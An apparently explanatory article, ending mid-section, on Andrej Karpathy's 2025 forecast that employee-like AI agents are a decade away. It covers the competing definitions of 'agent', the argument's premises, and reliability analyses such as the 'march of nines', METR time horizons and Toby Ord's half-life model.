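# The late-2025 argument that working AI agents would take a decade

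## From the "year of agents" to the "decade of agents"

The "decade of agents" is a forecast that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made several times in 2025, most prominently in an October interview. Many software developers use "AI agent" to mean a language model that calls tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, such as by searching files, running programs or clicking through web pages until the task is complete. Executives at several companies had called 2025 "the year of agents". Karpathy answered that agents able to do the work of an employee or an intern were about ten years away. That autumn, two other prominent researchers, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, argued that language models lacked something important that further scaling would not supply.

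### How a language model becomes an agent

Suppose an online shop's checkout program has a bug that subtracts every coupon twice, so customers pay too little. A programmer asks an agent to find and fix the bug.

The agent's core is a language model, a neural network that consists, in effect, of a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine what text the model produces from the text it receives, and developers set them by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly toward values that would have predicted better. Karpathy explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this does two separate things. The model picks up knowledge, and it also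 acquires general procedures for spotting a pattern and continuing it. At the shop, the knowledge covers the programming language and the usual ways totals go wrong. The general procedures let the model follow the conventions of code that was never in its training text.

The knowledge is blurry because the weights have little room for it. Patel gave figures for Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In the version with 70 billion weights, that leaves roughly 0.07 bits of storage for each token read. The context window, which holds the text a model can consult directly while it works, takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and text in the context window to working memory. A model that answers questions about a book from its weights will often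 be roughly right, but it does much better with the chapter pasted in. The shop's checkout code therefore has to be in the context window before the model can do anything useful with it.

Pre-training alone produces a model that can continue a text about fixing bugs. To make the model reliably try to fix them, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights according to a score for the result. Bug fixing suits this method well because the score can come from running the code's tests. If the tests pass, the steps that led there become more likely. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Shawn Wang (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that pre-training is for knowledge and that later training, including reinforcement learning, is for "habitual behavior".

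Karpathy had learned from experience that the order of the stages matters. In OpenAI's early years he worked there on a project called Universe, which tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents were not built on a language model. An agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy told Patel that the attempt came "way too early", and counted it among several times the field had pursued agents before the groundwork existed.

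An ordinary computer program wrapped around the trained model turns it into an agent. The program sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools for tasks such as searching the code, opening a file, editing it and running the tests. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the instruction, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. For the coupon bug, the model might first search for the word "coupon", then open the two files that contain it, run the tests to see the wrong total, delete the duplicated line and run the tests again. When the model's reply contains no tool call, the program stops and gives the programmer a list of changes to review.

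The model's weights stay fixed throughout. What the agent learned about the shop was in its context window, so the next session starts without it unless some program has saved notes. Karpathy compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories.

Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for this kind of work could take several hundred bugs from real projects and score each agent by the share it repairs. These scores make models easy to compare, but they don't show whether the shop's owner should let an agent change the checkout unsupervised. Much of the disagreement in 2025 came from the difference between scoring well on a benchmark and being fit to work unsupervised.

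### January 2025: the slogan and the first reply

The slogan came in large part from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that the world was "just on the verge" of agents and that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to doing things for people. His examples, according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. Later that week OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, then declared 2025 the "Year of AI Agents", according to TMTPOST's *2025 Will Be the Year of AI Agents, Says OpenAI* (2025). Both men were promoting a product their company launched that week.

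Others made similar predictions. Every's *Who Wins the AI Agent Battle?* (2025) pairs Weil's remark with a prediction by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that his company would have an agent as capable as a "mid-level" engineer by the end of 2025. The "year of agents" slogan covered both this claim and the far smaller one that an agent could book a table.

Karpathy replied almost at once, in a post on X on 23 January that the consultancy Global Advisors quotes. He wrote that "2025-2035 is the decade of agents" and imagined people setting up organizations of Operators for long-running tasks, even running a company. The phrase therefore began as a fairly enthusiastic comment on a particular product. Operator could order a delivery, but it was far from a virtual employee. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Operator in his newsletter thezvi the following week, summarized Karpathy as excited about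 the long term but of the view that the good part was not ready.

Operator, as released, gave his view some support. It beat earlier systems on benchmarks, by a lot in general computer use and slightly in web browsing. But according to OpenAI's own documentation, as Mowshowitz reports it, Operator made errors on 13 percent of standard tasks, including serious ones, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5 percent of tasks. Asking the user to confirm important steps cut those rates by about 90 percent, but used up some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

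Karpathy co-founded OpenAI in 2015, moved to Tesla in 2017 to lead its AI work on self-driving, left in 2022, and returned briefly to OpenAI in 2023. By 2025 he was running his own AI education company, Eureka Labs, so his business did not depend on selling agents. He was not hostile to AI coding tools either. In February 2025 he coined the term "vibe coding" for letting a model write a program while the user barely looks at the code.

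### The June talk

On 17 June 2025 Karpathy spoke in San Francisco at AI Startup School, an event the startup investor Y Combinator held largely for students. His talk, *Andrej Karpathy: Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy 2025), was mainly about how language models were changing software. He spent only about a minute on his forecast about agents, but he gave his reason for it more plainly there than anywhere else.

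His reason was a ride he took in 2013, when a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him around Palo Alto for about half an hour. The car drove on highways and city streets, and nobody had to touch the controls. He concluded that self-driving was imminent, and he later spent five years working on the problem at Tesla. Twelve years after the ride, engineers were still working on it, and Waymo's seemingly driverless cars still relied on people who could help remotely. He said software is tricky in the same way driving is. When he heard people call 2025 the year of agents, he got "very concerned", and he told the audience that this would be the decade of agents and that humans would have to stay in the loop.

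The story supports a forecast of slow progress better than one of failure. Electrek's report on the talk, *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025), noted that Waymo by then operated more than 1,000 vehicles and was completing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, though how much remote help the cars needed was unclear. Karpathy said that self-driving was "definitely going to succeed". The ride is good evidence that a flawless demonstration can precede a working service by many years. But it is only one case, from a field where a mistake can kill someone, and it doesn't show how long a program that edits code will take to get from demonstration to working product.

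He gave a smaller example from software, an app called MenuGen that generates pictures of dishes from a photograph of a restaurant menu. He used a model to write the code and had the app running on his laptop within a few hours. Making it a real service, with logins, payments and a web address, took another week, and he spent nearly all of that clicking through settings pages in a browser. He complained that he was following on-screen instructions the computer could have carried out itself.

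He therefore advised the students to build products with what he called an autonomy slider, which lets the user decide how much to hand over. His example was the coding tool Cursor, which at one end completes the line a programmer is typing and at the other works on the whole project alone. With the coupon bug, a cautious programmer would find the faulty line and accept a suggested correction, while a bolder one would hand over the complaint and wait for a finished repair. Karpathy kept to small steps in his own work. An agent could give him a thousand changed lines in an instant, but he still had to check them for bugs and security holes, so he remained the bottleneck. He expected the slider to move gradually toward full autonomy over roughly the next decade, with useful products throughout that time rather than only at the end.

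### Three interviews in the autumn

The argument reached a wider audience through Patel's podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers. Within two months he spoke to Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever.

Richard Sutton's interview appeared on 26 September 2025. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, invented several of its main techniques, and had won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. He regards large language models as a dead end. According to Patel's reconstruction of the argument in the episode description for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), these models cannot learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will change this without a new architecture. Sutton had an intellectual stake, since he has spent his career on the alternative he favors, learning from the results of one's own actions.

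Karpathy's interview followed on 17 October. He disagreed with Sutton on a basic point. The failure of Universe had taught him that agents needed a language model as their foundation, and he saw pre-training as a practical substitute for what evolution does for animals. He thought agents still lacked several other parts, including continual learning and the ability to operate a computer, and guessed that working through them would take about a decade.

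Ilya Sutskever joined the argument in an interview on 25 November. He had co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped to start the modern boom in neural networks. He was also a founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, when he left after taking part in the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that the company had raised $3 billion and that he divided recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He called his firm "squarely an age of research company", so his investors were paying for the kind of work he expected the new period to bring. Like Weil in January, he was not a neutral observer, though that doesn't make him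 wrong. He later clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

The three interviews are not independent findings. Patel, who hosted all three, has a long-standing interest in continual learning, and he put a version of Sutton's case directly to Karpathy. The guests also disagreed about whether language models were the right place to start. Of the three, Karpathy made the claim that is most directly about agents and includes a timeline in years.

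It was also the most widely repeated, and it became more absolute in the retelling. Coacci (2025), *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, ran in the business magazine Fortune under a headline that gave agents a decade "before they even work". Karpathy did say that they "just don't work", but he was answering a question about when one would give an agent the job of a human employee. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed the difference the day after the interview. He had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, because he defined an agent as a model running tools in a loop, and useful coding agents of that kind had already arrived.

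Karpathy began the interview by telling Patel that "decade of agents" was "a reaction to a pre-existing quote", though he could not remember whose. The quote had provoked him because he saw "over-prediction going on in the industry". In the same answer, he called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used Claude and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, every day. Timothy Lee, who wrote about the conversation in his newsletter Understanding AI, found him impatient both with people who dismissed AI and with those who oversold it.

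## What Karpathy meant by an agent, and why he said a decade

Patel then asked what would take so long, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He said to think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern" that one would hire. He suggested that Patel consider the people on his own staff and ask when he would prefer to give their work to Claude or Codex. This standard is a little vague, since an intern needs far more supervision than most employees do, but it was well above anything Patel could get from Claude or Codex at the time.

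### Two meanings of "agent"

Simon Willison had settled on a much lower bar a month earlier. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) wrote that a large language model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had avoided the word for two years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He once asked people on Twitter for definitions, received 211, and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups. His wording is close to one that Hannah Moran of Anthropic offered at a workshop in May 2025, when Willison was exasperated that speakers kept using the word without defining it.

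Willison mentions a goal because the loop has to stop somewhere. He considered requiring that a user set the goal, but didn't because in some systems one model already sets goals for another. He doesn't require any special memory either. The earlier steps in the loop serve as short-term memory, and he thinks more tools are the most promising way to add long-term memory.

His definition describes a mechanism, so a programmer can tell whether something is an agent by looking at how it works. Karpathy's describes a role, whatever the mechanism, so the same product can easily be an agent in one sense and not the other.

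Suppose a coding agent fixes the online shop's coupon bug without help, a job that would take a programmer 30 minutes. The system is an agent in the tool-loop sense, and would be even if the fix had failed. But a single repair is weak evidence that it is an agent in the employee sense, because it doesn't show how the system would do in its second week at the shop.

Now suppose the shop wants someone to look after the checkout for six months. That is about 1,000 working hours, or 2,000 half-hour tasks, but the work won't arrive as 2,000 separate tasks, each with its own test. An employee might hear in the first week that the accountant needs refunds recorded in a particular way, and would still be recording them that way in the fifth month. They would use the payment company's website, work out which complaints mattered, and ask what to do when two requests conflicted. A program could start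 a new tool loop every morning and load the notes from the day before, and each run would be an agent by Willison's definition. But whether the program was anything like an employee would depend on how well it used what it had learned.

Running for a long time is not enough. Lee Robinson, an engineer at SpaceX, told Stanford students in the autumn of 2026 that agents could already run in the background for hours or days, according to Zhao Ying's *AI时代，每个新产品“不做Agent入口，就沦为其他Agent的数据”*. He said he expected them to run for weeks or months within another six to twelve months. He was describing products his company was building. Even if he is right, an agent that runs from January to June could make the same mistake in June that it made in January.

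Some jobs fall between these two cases. Karpathy's example was call-center work, which is close to a string of short tasks because employees have one brief conversation after another, change a few database entries each time and need little knowledge of the rest of the company. Even there he did not expect full replacement at first. He imagined AI taking 80 percent of the calls and passing the rest to people, each of whom might supervise five AI systems, and he said he would wait a year or two to see whether companies rehired some of the staff they had let go. He contrasted this with radiology, a job the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted AI would eliminate. Computer vision became very good at reading the images, but radiologists also deal with patients and much else, and their numbers kept growing.

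Willison dislikes the employee sense, and in September 2025 he called agents of that kind "science fiction". His main reason was accountability, since a person can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, whereas putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. Karpathy also listed learning from mistakes among the abilities agents lack, but a better memory would not make an agent responsible, because responsibility depends on law and on how employers organize work. Karpathy's hiring test does not mention responsibility. An employer could reasonably prefer a person for this reason even if an agent did the work equally well, so fixing every technical problem on Karpathy's list might still not produce something people would hire.

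### The argument and its premises

Karpathy gave most of his argument in two short answers. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is something one would hire to do the work of an employee or intern.
2. Current systems fall short of this. They lack intelligence, they are not multimodal enough (they handle images, sound and video less well than text), they cannot operate a computer properly, and they have neither continual learning nor a memory for what people tell them.
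3. These problems are tractable, but difficult.
4. About 15 years of watching predictions in AI suggest that working through such problems will take about a decade.

The first premise is a choice of definition, and much of the argument depends on it. Few people disputed the second premise in October 2025. Willison, who was pleased with his coding agents, agreed that an agent with continual learning that could replace a person would not arrive that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the interview almost line by line in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, also accepted that agents could not yet do most of an employee's work. But a decade seemed to him "like an eternity". He thought that missing context and particular failures in computer use were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that people could solve a lot of this quickly if they put in the work.

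Later in the interview, Patel asked which part of human intelligence AI had most failed to reproduce, and Karpathy answered by comparing parts of the brain with existing AI. The transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reminded him of cortical tissue because it can learn patterns in almost any kind of data. He considered the prefrontal cortex covered by the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and he thought reinforcement learning did a bit of what the basal ganglia do. He could not say what would correspond to the hippocampus, which is important for forming new memories in people, and he saw no real counterpart to the amygdala, which he associated with emotions and instincts. He thought engineers could perhaps skip the cerebellum.

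It's hard to get a timetable out of this list. Mowshowitz complained that he wanted to know which capabilities were missing, not which brain parts, and that seems right. If engineers can leave out the cerebellum, a missing brain part isn't necessarily a missing requirement, and someone still has to show that an AI needs an equivalent of the amygdala to do office work. Karpathy called the analogies imperfect and doubted that anyone should try to build a copy of the brain. A few minutes earlier, he had told Patel that he was very careful about comparing AI to animals because their brains came from evolution, a very different process. The hippocampus is the most useful item on the list because it corresponds to the memory problem he had already named.

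### Does everything on the list have to be fixed?

The answer may well be yes for an agent that could take any office job, but it is clearly no for a useful agent. Karpathy himself supplied the best evidence. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He credited higher quality, better coherence over long tasks and more tenacity, which might count as intelligence, the first item on his October list. He did not say that anyone had solved continual learning or computer use, but he described the change as extremely disruptive to the way programmers normally work.

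The podcaster Rob Wiblin says Karpathy completely reversed his view within two months of calling agents "slop". That is about right for coding. It is less clear that Karpathy reversed his forecast about agents as employees, because an agent can complete a large programming task and still be unable to hold the six-month job at the shop. Wiblin also thinks important gaps remain, particularly in complex real-world tasks.

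Working on all the problems at once could also shorten the decade, and people were already doing this by October 2025. Karpathy mentioned companies training computer-using agents on top of language models, a method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that could help models handle much longer contexts, and several papers on getting models to review their own work. When separate teams work on separate problems at the same time, solving them all takes only as long as solving the slowest one.

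This helps less if an agent needs every item. Suppose researchers have an even chance of solving each of five problems within five years, independently of the others. Their chance of solving all five in that time is one in 32, or about 3 percent. To have an even chance of solving all five, they would need about an 87 percent chance on each. These numbers are only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. A more capable model would probably use a computer better and also keep better notes, so progress on one problem is likely to bring progress on others. That raises the chance of solving all five, though nobody in the 2025 discussion offered a good estimate of how much.

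The third premise, that the problems are tractable but hard, does little to narrow down the date, since it implies only that they will be solved eventually but not immediately. Patel had asked about the date after saying that he could not tell whether continual learning would take five, ten or fifty years. Karpathy did not give a separate estimate for continual learning or for anything else on the list.

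### Where the ten years came from

Asked why he had said a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy answered that the figure was his own intuition, from about 15 years in the field. "If I just average it out," he said, "it just feels like a decade to me." He did not say what he was averaging. It was more likely his general impression of how predictions in AI had turned out than the times that the different problems would take. Averaging those times would be the wrong method, because the job isn't done until the last problem is solved.

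In recounting that experience, he gave the most detail about a series of attempts to build agents too early. Around 2013, researchers began using deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) to train systems to play Atari video games. These systems had to act as well as perceive, so Karpathy counts them as an early round of agents. Much of the field, including OpenAI, worked on games for several years, which he now regards as a misstep. He was suspicious of it at the time because he wanted something more like an accountant and could not see how getting better at games would lead to one.

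His alternative was the web-browsing project within OpenAI's Universe. Wallstreetcn's *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, which summarizes an undated talk of his, calls the project World of Bits and says he worked on it in 2016 with Tim Shi and Jim Fan. They wanted agents to do useful tasks, such as booking a flight or ordering food, on very simple web pages. The only method they had was reinforcement learning, and the project failed. In the talk, Karpathy said the right thing to do in 2016 would have been to forget about agents and build language models.

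Karpathy had therefore been right about the goal but wrong about the starting point, and in October 2025 he suspected that agents might still be "missing some parts of that stack". The history supports some caution, because some abilities depend on others, and work on the later ones can be largely wasted until the earlier ones exist. It also took almost nine years to get from World of Bits to OpenAI's Operator, which is close to his estimate of a decade. But much of that time went into building the language models that the first project lacked, and those existed by 2025. Mowshowitz agreed that people had tried to build agents too soon but drew the opposite conclusion about speed, writing that new capabilities tend to come quickly once the groundwork is in place. Which of them is right depends on whether memory and continual learning need another foundation as large as the language model,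 or mostly need engineering on top of the existing one.

Karpathy's figure of ten years may also be a rough way of saying that something is real but a long way off. In the talk that Wallstreetcn summarizes, he had already told developers to be prepared to spend ten years making agents work, and compared agents to self-driving cars and virtual reality. The talk appears to be several years older than the interview, because in it he said that people building agents probably didn't need reinforcement learning, which was no longer true in 2025. If so, several years of progress had not shortened his estimate.

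One piece of evidence Karpathy gave Patel came from an experiment rather than from memory. Some years earlier he had rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun made in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and then improved it using ideas from the following 33 years. Better algorithms alone cut the error rate by half. To go further, he had to use ten times as much training data and train for much longer. He concluded that progress comes from data, hardware, software and algorithms together, with none of them far ahead of the rest, and he expected this to stay broadly true for the next ten years.

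Mowshowitz's first objection was that AI can progress without every ingredient improving. If one ingredient stayed at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the others got modern methods and budgets, the result would presumably still be a much better model. His more important objection was that AI progress was speeding up, partly because AI was beginning to help with AI research, so the years from 2015 to 2025 were a poor guide to the next ten. The digit experiment doesn't really answer either objection. It shows what went into improving one small network over three decades, which is little help in predicting how long a memory system for agents will take, or how fast progress will be when far more people and money are devoted to the problem.

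Karpathy's intuition deserves some weight in a forecast like this. He had worked in both research and industry, had tried to build this kind of product himself, and had repeatedly seen people he described as very reputable get their predictions wrong. But confident predictions that failed are easy to remember, and his career also included surprises in the other direction. He told Patel that a paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, "blew my mind", because he had not realized how little extra training would turn a text predictor into an assistant. He also said he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in AI. At that rate, roughly one every five to seven years, a decade should bring one or two more, and he could not know how they would affect his list.

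Results after the interview went against the rule that people in AI expect too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months of results cannot refute a ten-year forecast, especially one about holding a job, which most of the forecasts did not measure. But they do weaken the fourth premise, since Karpathy supported it largely by arguing that others had been too optimistic.

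### Three different claims about ten years

Karpathy used "a decade" for at least three things, and he switched between them so quickly that readers may understandably confuse them.

Karpathy began by telling Patel that people would be working with agents for a decade and that the agents would keep getting better. This claim is modest and very likely true. Agents that were already useful in 2026 would not be evidence against it, because useful agents can still improve.

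Less than a minute later he said it would take about a decade to work through the problems that kept agents from being like employees. This is the stronger claim, and the one the four premises are meant to support. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* reported the "decade of agents" and the ten years needed to fix the deficits as a single forecast, which is understandable because he made the two statements so close together.

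The last claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it gave the episode its title. Karpathy said he had kept OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He noted that people now usually leave out physical work, which he considered a major concession because he guessed that purely digital knowledge work made up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reported that he believed AGI was "at least a decade away" and combined this with his criticism of current agents. But "at least" turns a rough central guess into a minimum. In a later post that Roytburg also quotes, Karpathy wrote that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline for AGI.

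In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Daniel Miessler (2025) objected that the forecast depended on this definition, which he thought was good computer science but not the best one to use at the moment. He also argued that people should judge whole AI systems, not just the language model inside them. This applies to the employee claim too, because a program around the model might supply notes, reminders and checks that the model lacks.

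Of the two stronger claims, the one about employee-like agents should have an earlier date than the one about AGI, perhaps by several years. A system that could do any economically valuable task could do an intern's job, but an agent could do one intern's job and be useless at most others. Mowshowitz suspected that Karpathy's standard for an agent was so high that it amounted to AGI, which would explain why he gave both ten years. Karpathy's estimate, which he reached by feel, may also have been too rough to separate them. An agent that held a call-center job for six months in 2027 would be strong evidence against a decade for the first employee-like agents, but very weak evidence against a decade for AGI.

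## Reliability and the distance from demonstration to product

Solving every problem on Karpathy's list might still not produce a dependable agent, because an ability that works most of the time can fail too often for a company to rely on it. Karpathy calls the remaining work a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, the second brings it to 99 percent, and the third to 99.9 percent. He told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

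Each additional nine of reliability cuts failures by a factor of ten. Suppose an online shop uses a program to issue refunds. At 90 percent reliability, it gets 100 of every 1,000 refunds wrong. At 99 percent it gets 10 wrong, and at 99.9 percent it gets 1 wrong. If the second nine took a year, the third would take another year, though it would raise the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

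Karpathy based this rule on his five years at Tesla. He thought the self-driving team got through two or three nines in that time, or roughly one every two years, with more still to go. He wasn't sure of the count and gave no measurements, so this is a rule of thumb from one project.

### How small errors add up

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time.

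| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps before the chance of success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from this arithmetic, which people usually cite as a reason for pessimism about agents. Raising accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a benchmark of single steps. The length of job an agent can finish can therefore grow exponentially while progress on short tests seems to be slowing.

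### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measure of how long a task AI agents can complete comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person takes, which is usually longer than the agent needs. The paper's 170 tasks were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

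METR timed people on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half. For a success rate of 80 percent, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

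Kwa and colleagues found the 80 percent horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent means moving to far easier tasks. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, puts its 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at about 70 minutes.

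At the length of its 50 percent horizon, a model can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for an employer than an even chance on every task, because a manager can learn which jobs to hand over. But trying again won't help with the third that the model always fails.

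### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, saw a possible connection between the time-horizon data and the arithmetic of compounding errors. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The chance of success would then decay with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50 percent horizon would be the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a task twice as long.

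Because the model has only one adjustable number, it predicts that the 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original METR data Ord used, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord reasonably considered that close enough, given the noise.

Later models fit Ord's prediction less well. The six recent models in Metavert's list, released between November 2025 and April 2026, have ratios from about 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all below the predicted 0.32. At the predicted ratio, Opus 4.6 would have an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes.

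Some of this gap comes from how METR fits its curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. When the analyst changed Opus 4.6's results to perfect scores on every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The 80 percent horizon was then a little under a quarter of the 50 percent one, which is still a lower ratio than Ord predicted.

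Ord has since changed his mind. Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard, the chance of failure per minute, to rise or fall as a task goes on. The curve's shape parameter equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls, and Hamilton found that it was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. With that value, the predicted ratio drops from 0.32 to about 0.15, which is much closer to the measurements.

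Hamilton takes the falling hazard as a sign that agents get past problems as they work. That may be true, but Ord's 2025 paper had already suggested another explanation. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard across tasks will fall even if the hazard within each task is constant. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length, which shows that difficulty varies a great deal, so Ord's explanation probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

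### How long each nine might take

Ord's original model gives some support to Karpathy's rule. If the hazard halves at regular intervals, each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of time. The 50 percent horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and Ord calculated that at that rate each further nine would take about two years. This is close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla, probably by coincidence, since cars and coding agents have little in common.

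The pace has increased since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. With a constant hazard, adding a nine of reliability would take about 14 months. With the falling hazard that Hamilton found, it would take about two years, because longer horizons do less to reduce failures on short tasks. A task that agents complete 90 percent of the time would therefore reach 99.9 percent in roughly two and a half to four years, which is a long delay for a product that looks finished but well short of a decade.

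The estimate is shaky because nobody has good measurements at such high success rates. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones. Hamilton's curve fits the existing data about as well as METR's does, but Ord notes that it implies a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its new set, and had estimated the length of the others.

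### Agents that repair their own errors

The p^n formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. If the shop's coding agent deletes the wrong line, the tests fail, and the agent can restore the line and try another. Suppose each step is 99 percent reliable and the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting mistake, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent, the same gain as adding another nine of reliability to each step.

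Agents were already getting better at this before Karpathy's interview. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the 31 failures they examined by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. Half of the o1 failures came from giving up early or submitting work without checking it. However, few of METR's tasks heavily penalize a single mistake. The shop can reverse a bad edit before customers see it, but it may not recover a refund sent to the wrong person.

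Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay accurate over a long, simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best one in this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns.

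Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the job went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. They called this self-conditioning and suggested that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Larger models handled long inputs better, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

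The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could carry out in one turn while getting the right total at least 80 percent of the time. Models that had to answer immediately managed six at most. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99 percent reliability per addition.

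This is good evidence against treating compounding errors as a fixed limit on language models, but weaker evidence that agents can repair their work. The reasoning models mostly ignored their earlier answers instead of correcting them, and the scoring gave no credit for later corrections. An agent that maintains the shop's checkout can't ignore its earlier work, because new code depends on it.

### How far the self-driving comparison goes

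Karpathy told Patel that many of his intuitions came from self-driving, where the gap between demonstration and product was especially large because the consequences of failure were so severe. He thought serious software was similar, though casual vibe coding was not. One security hole could expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded".

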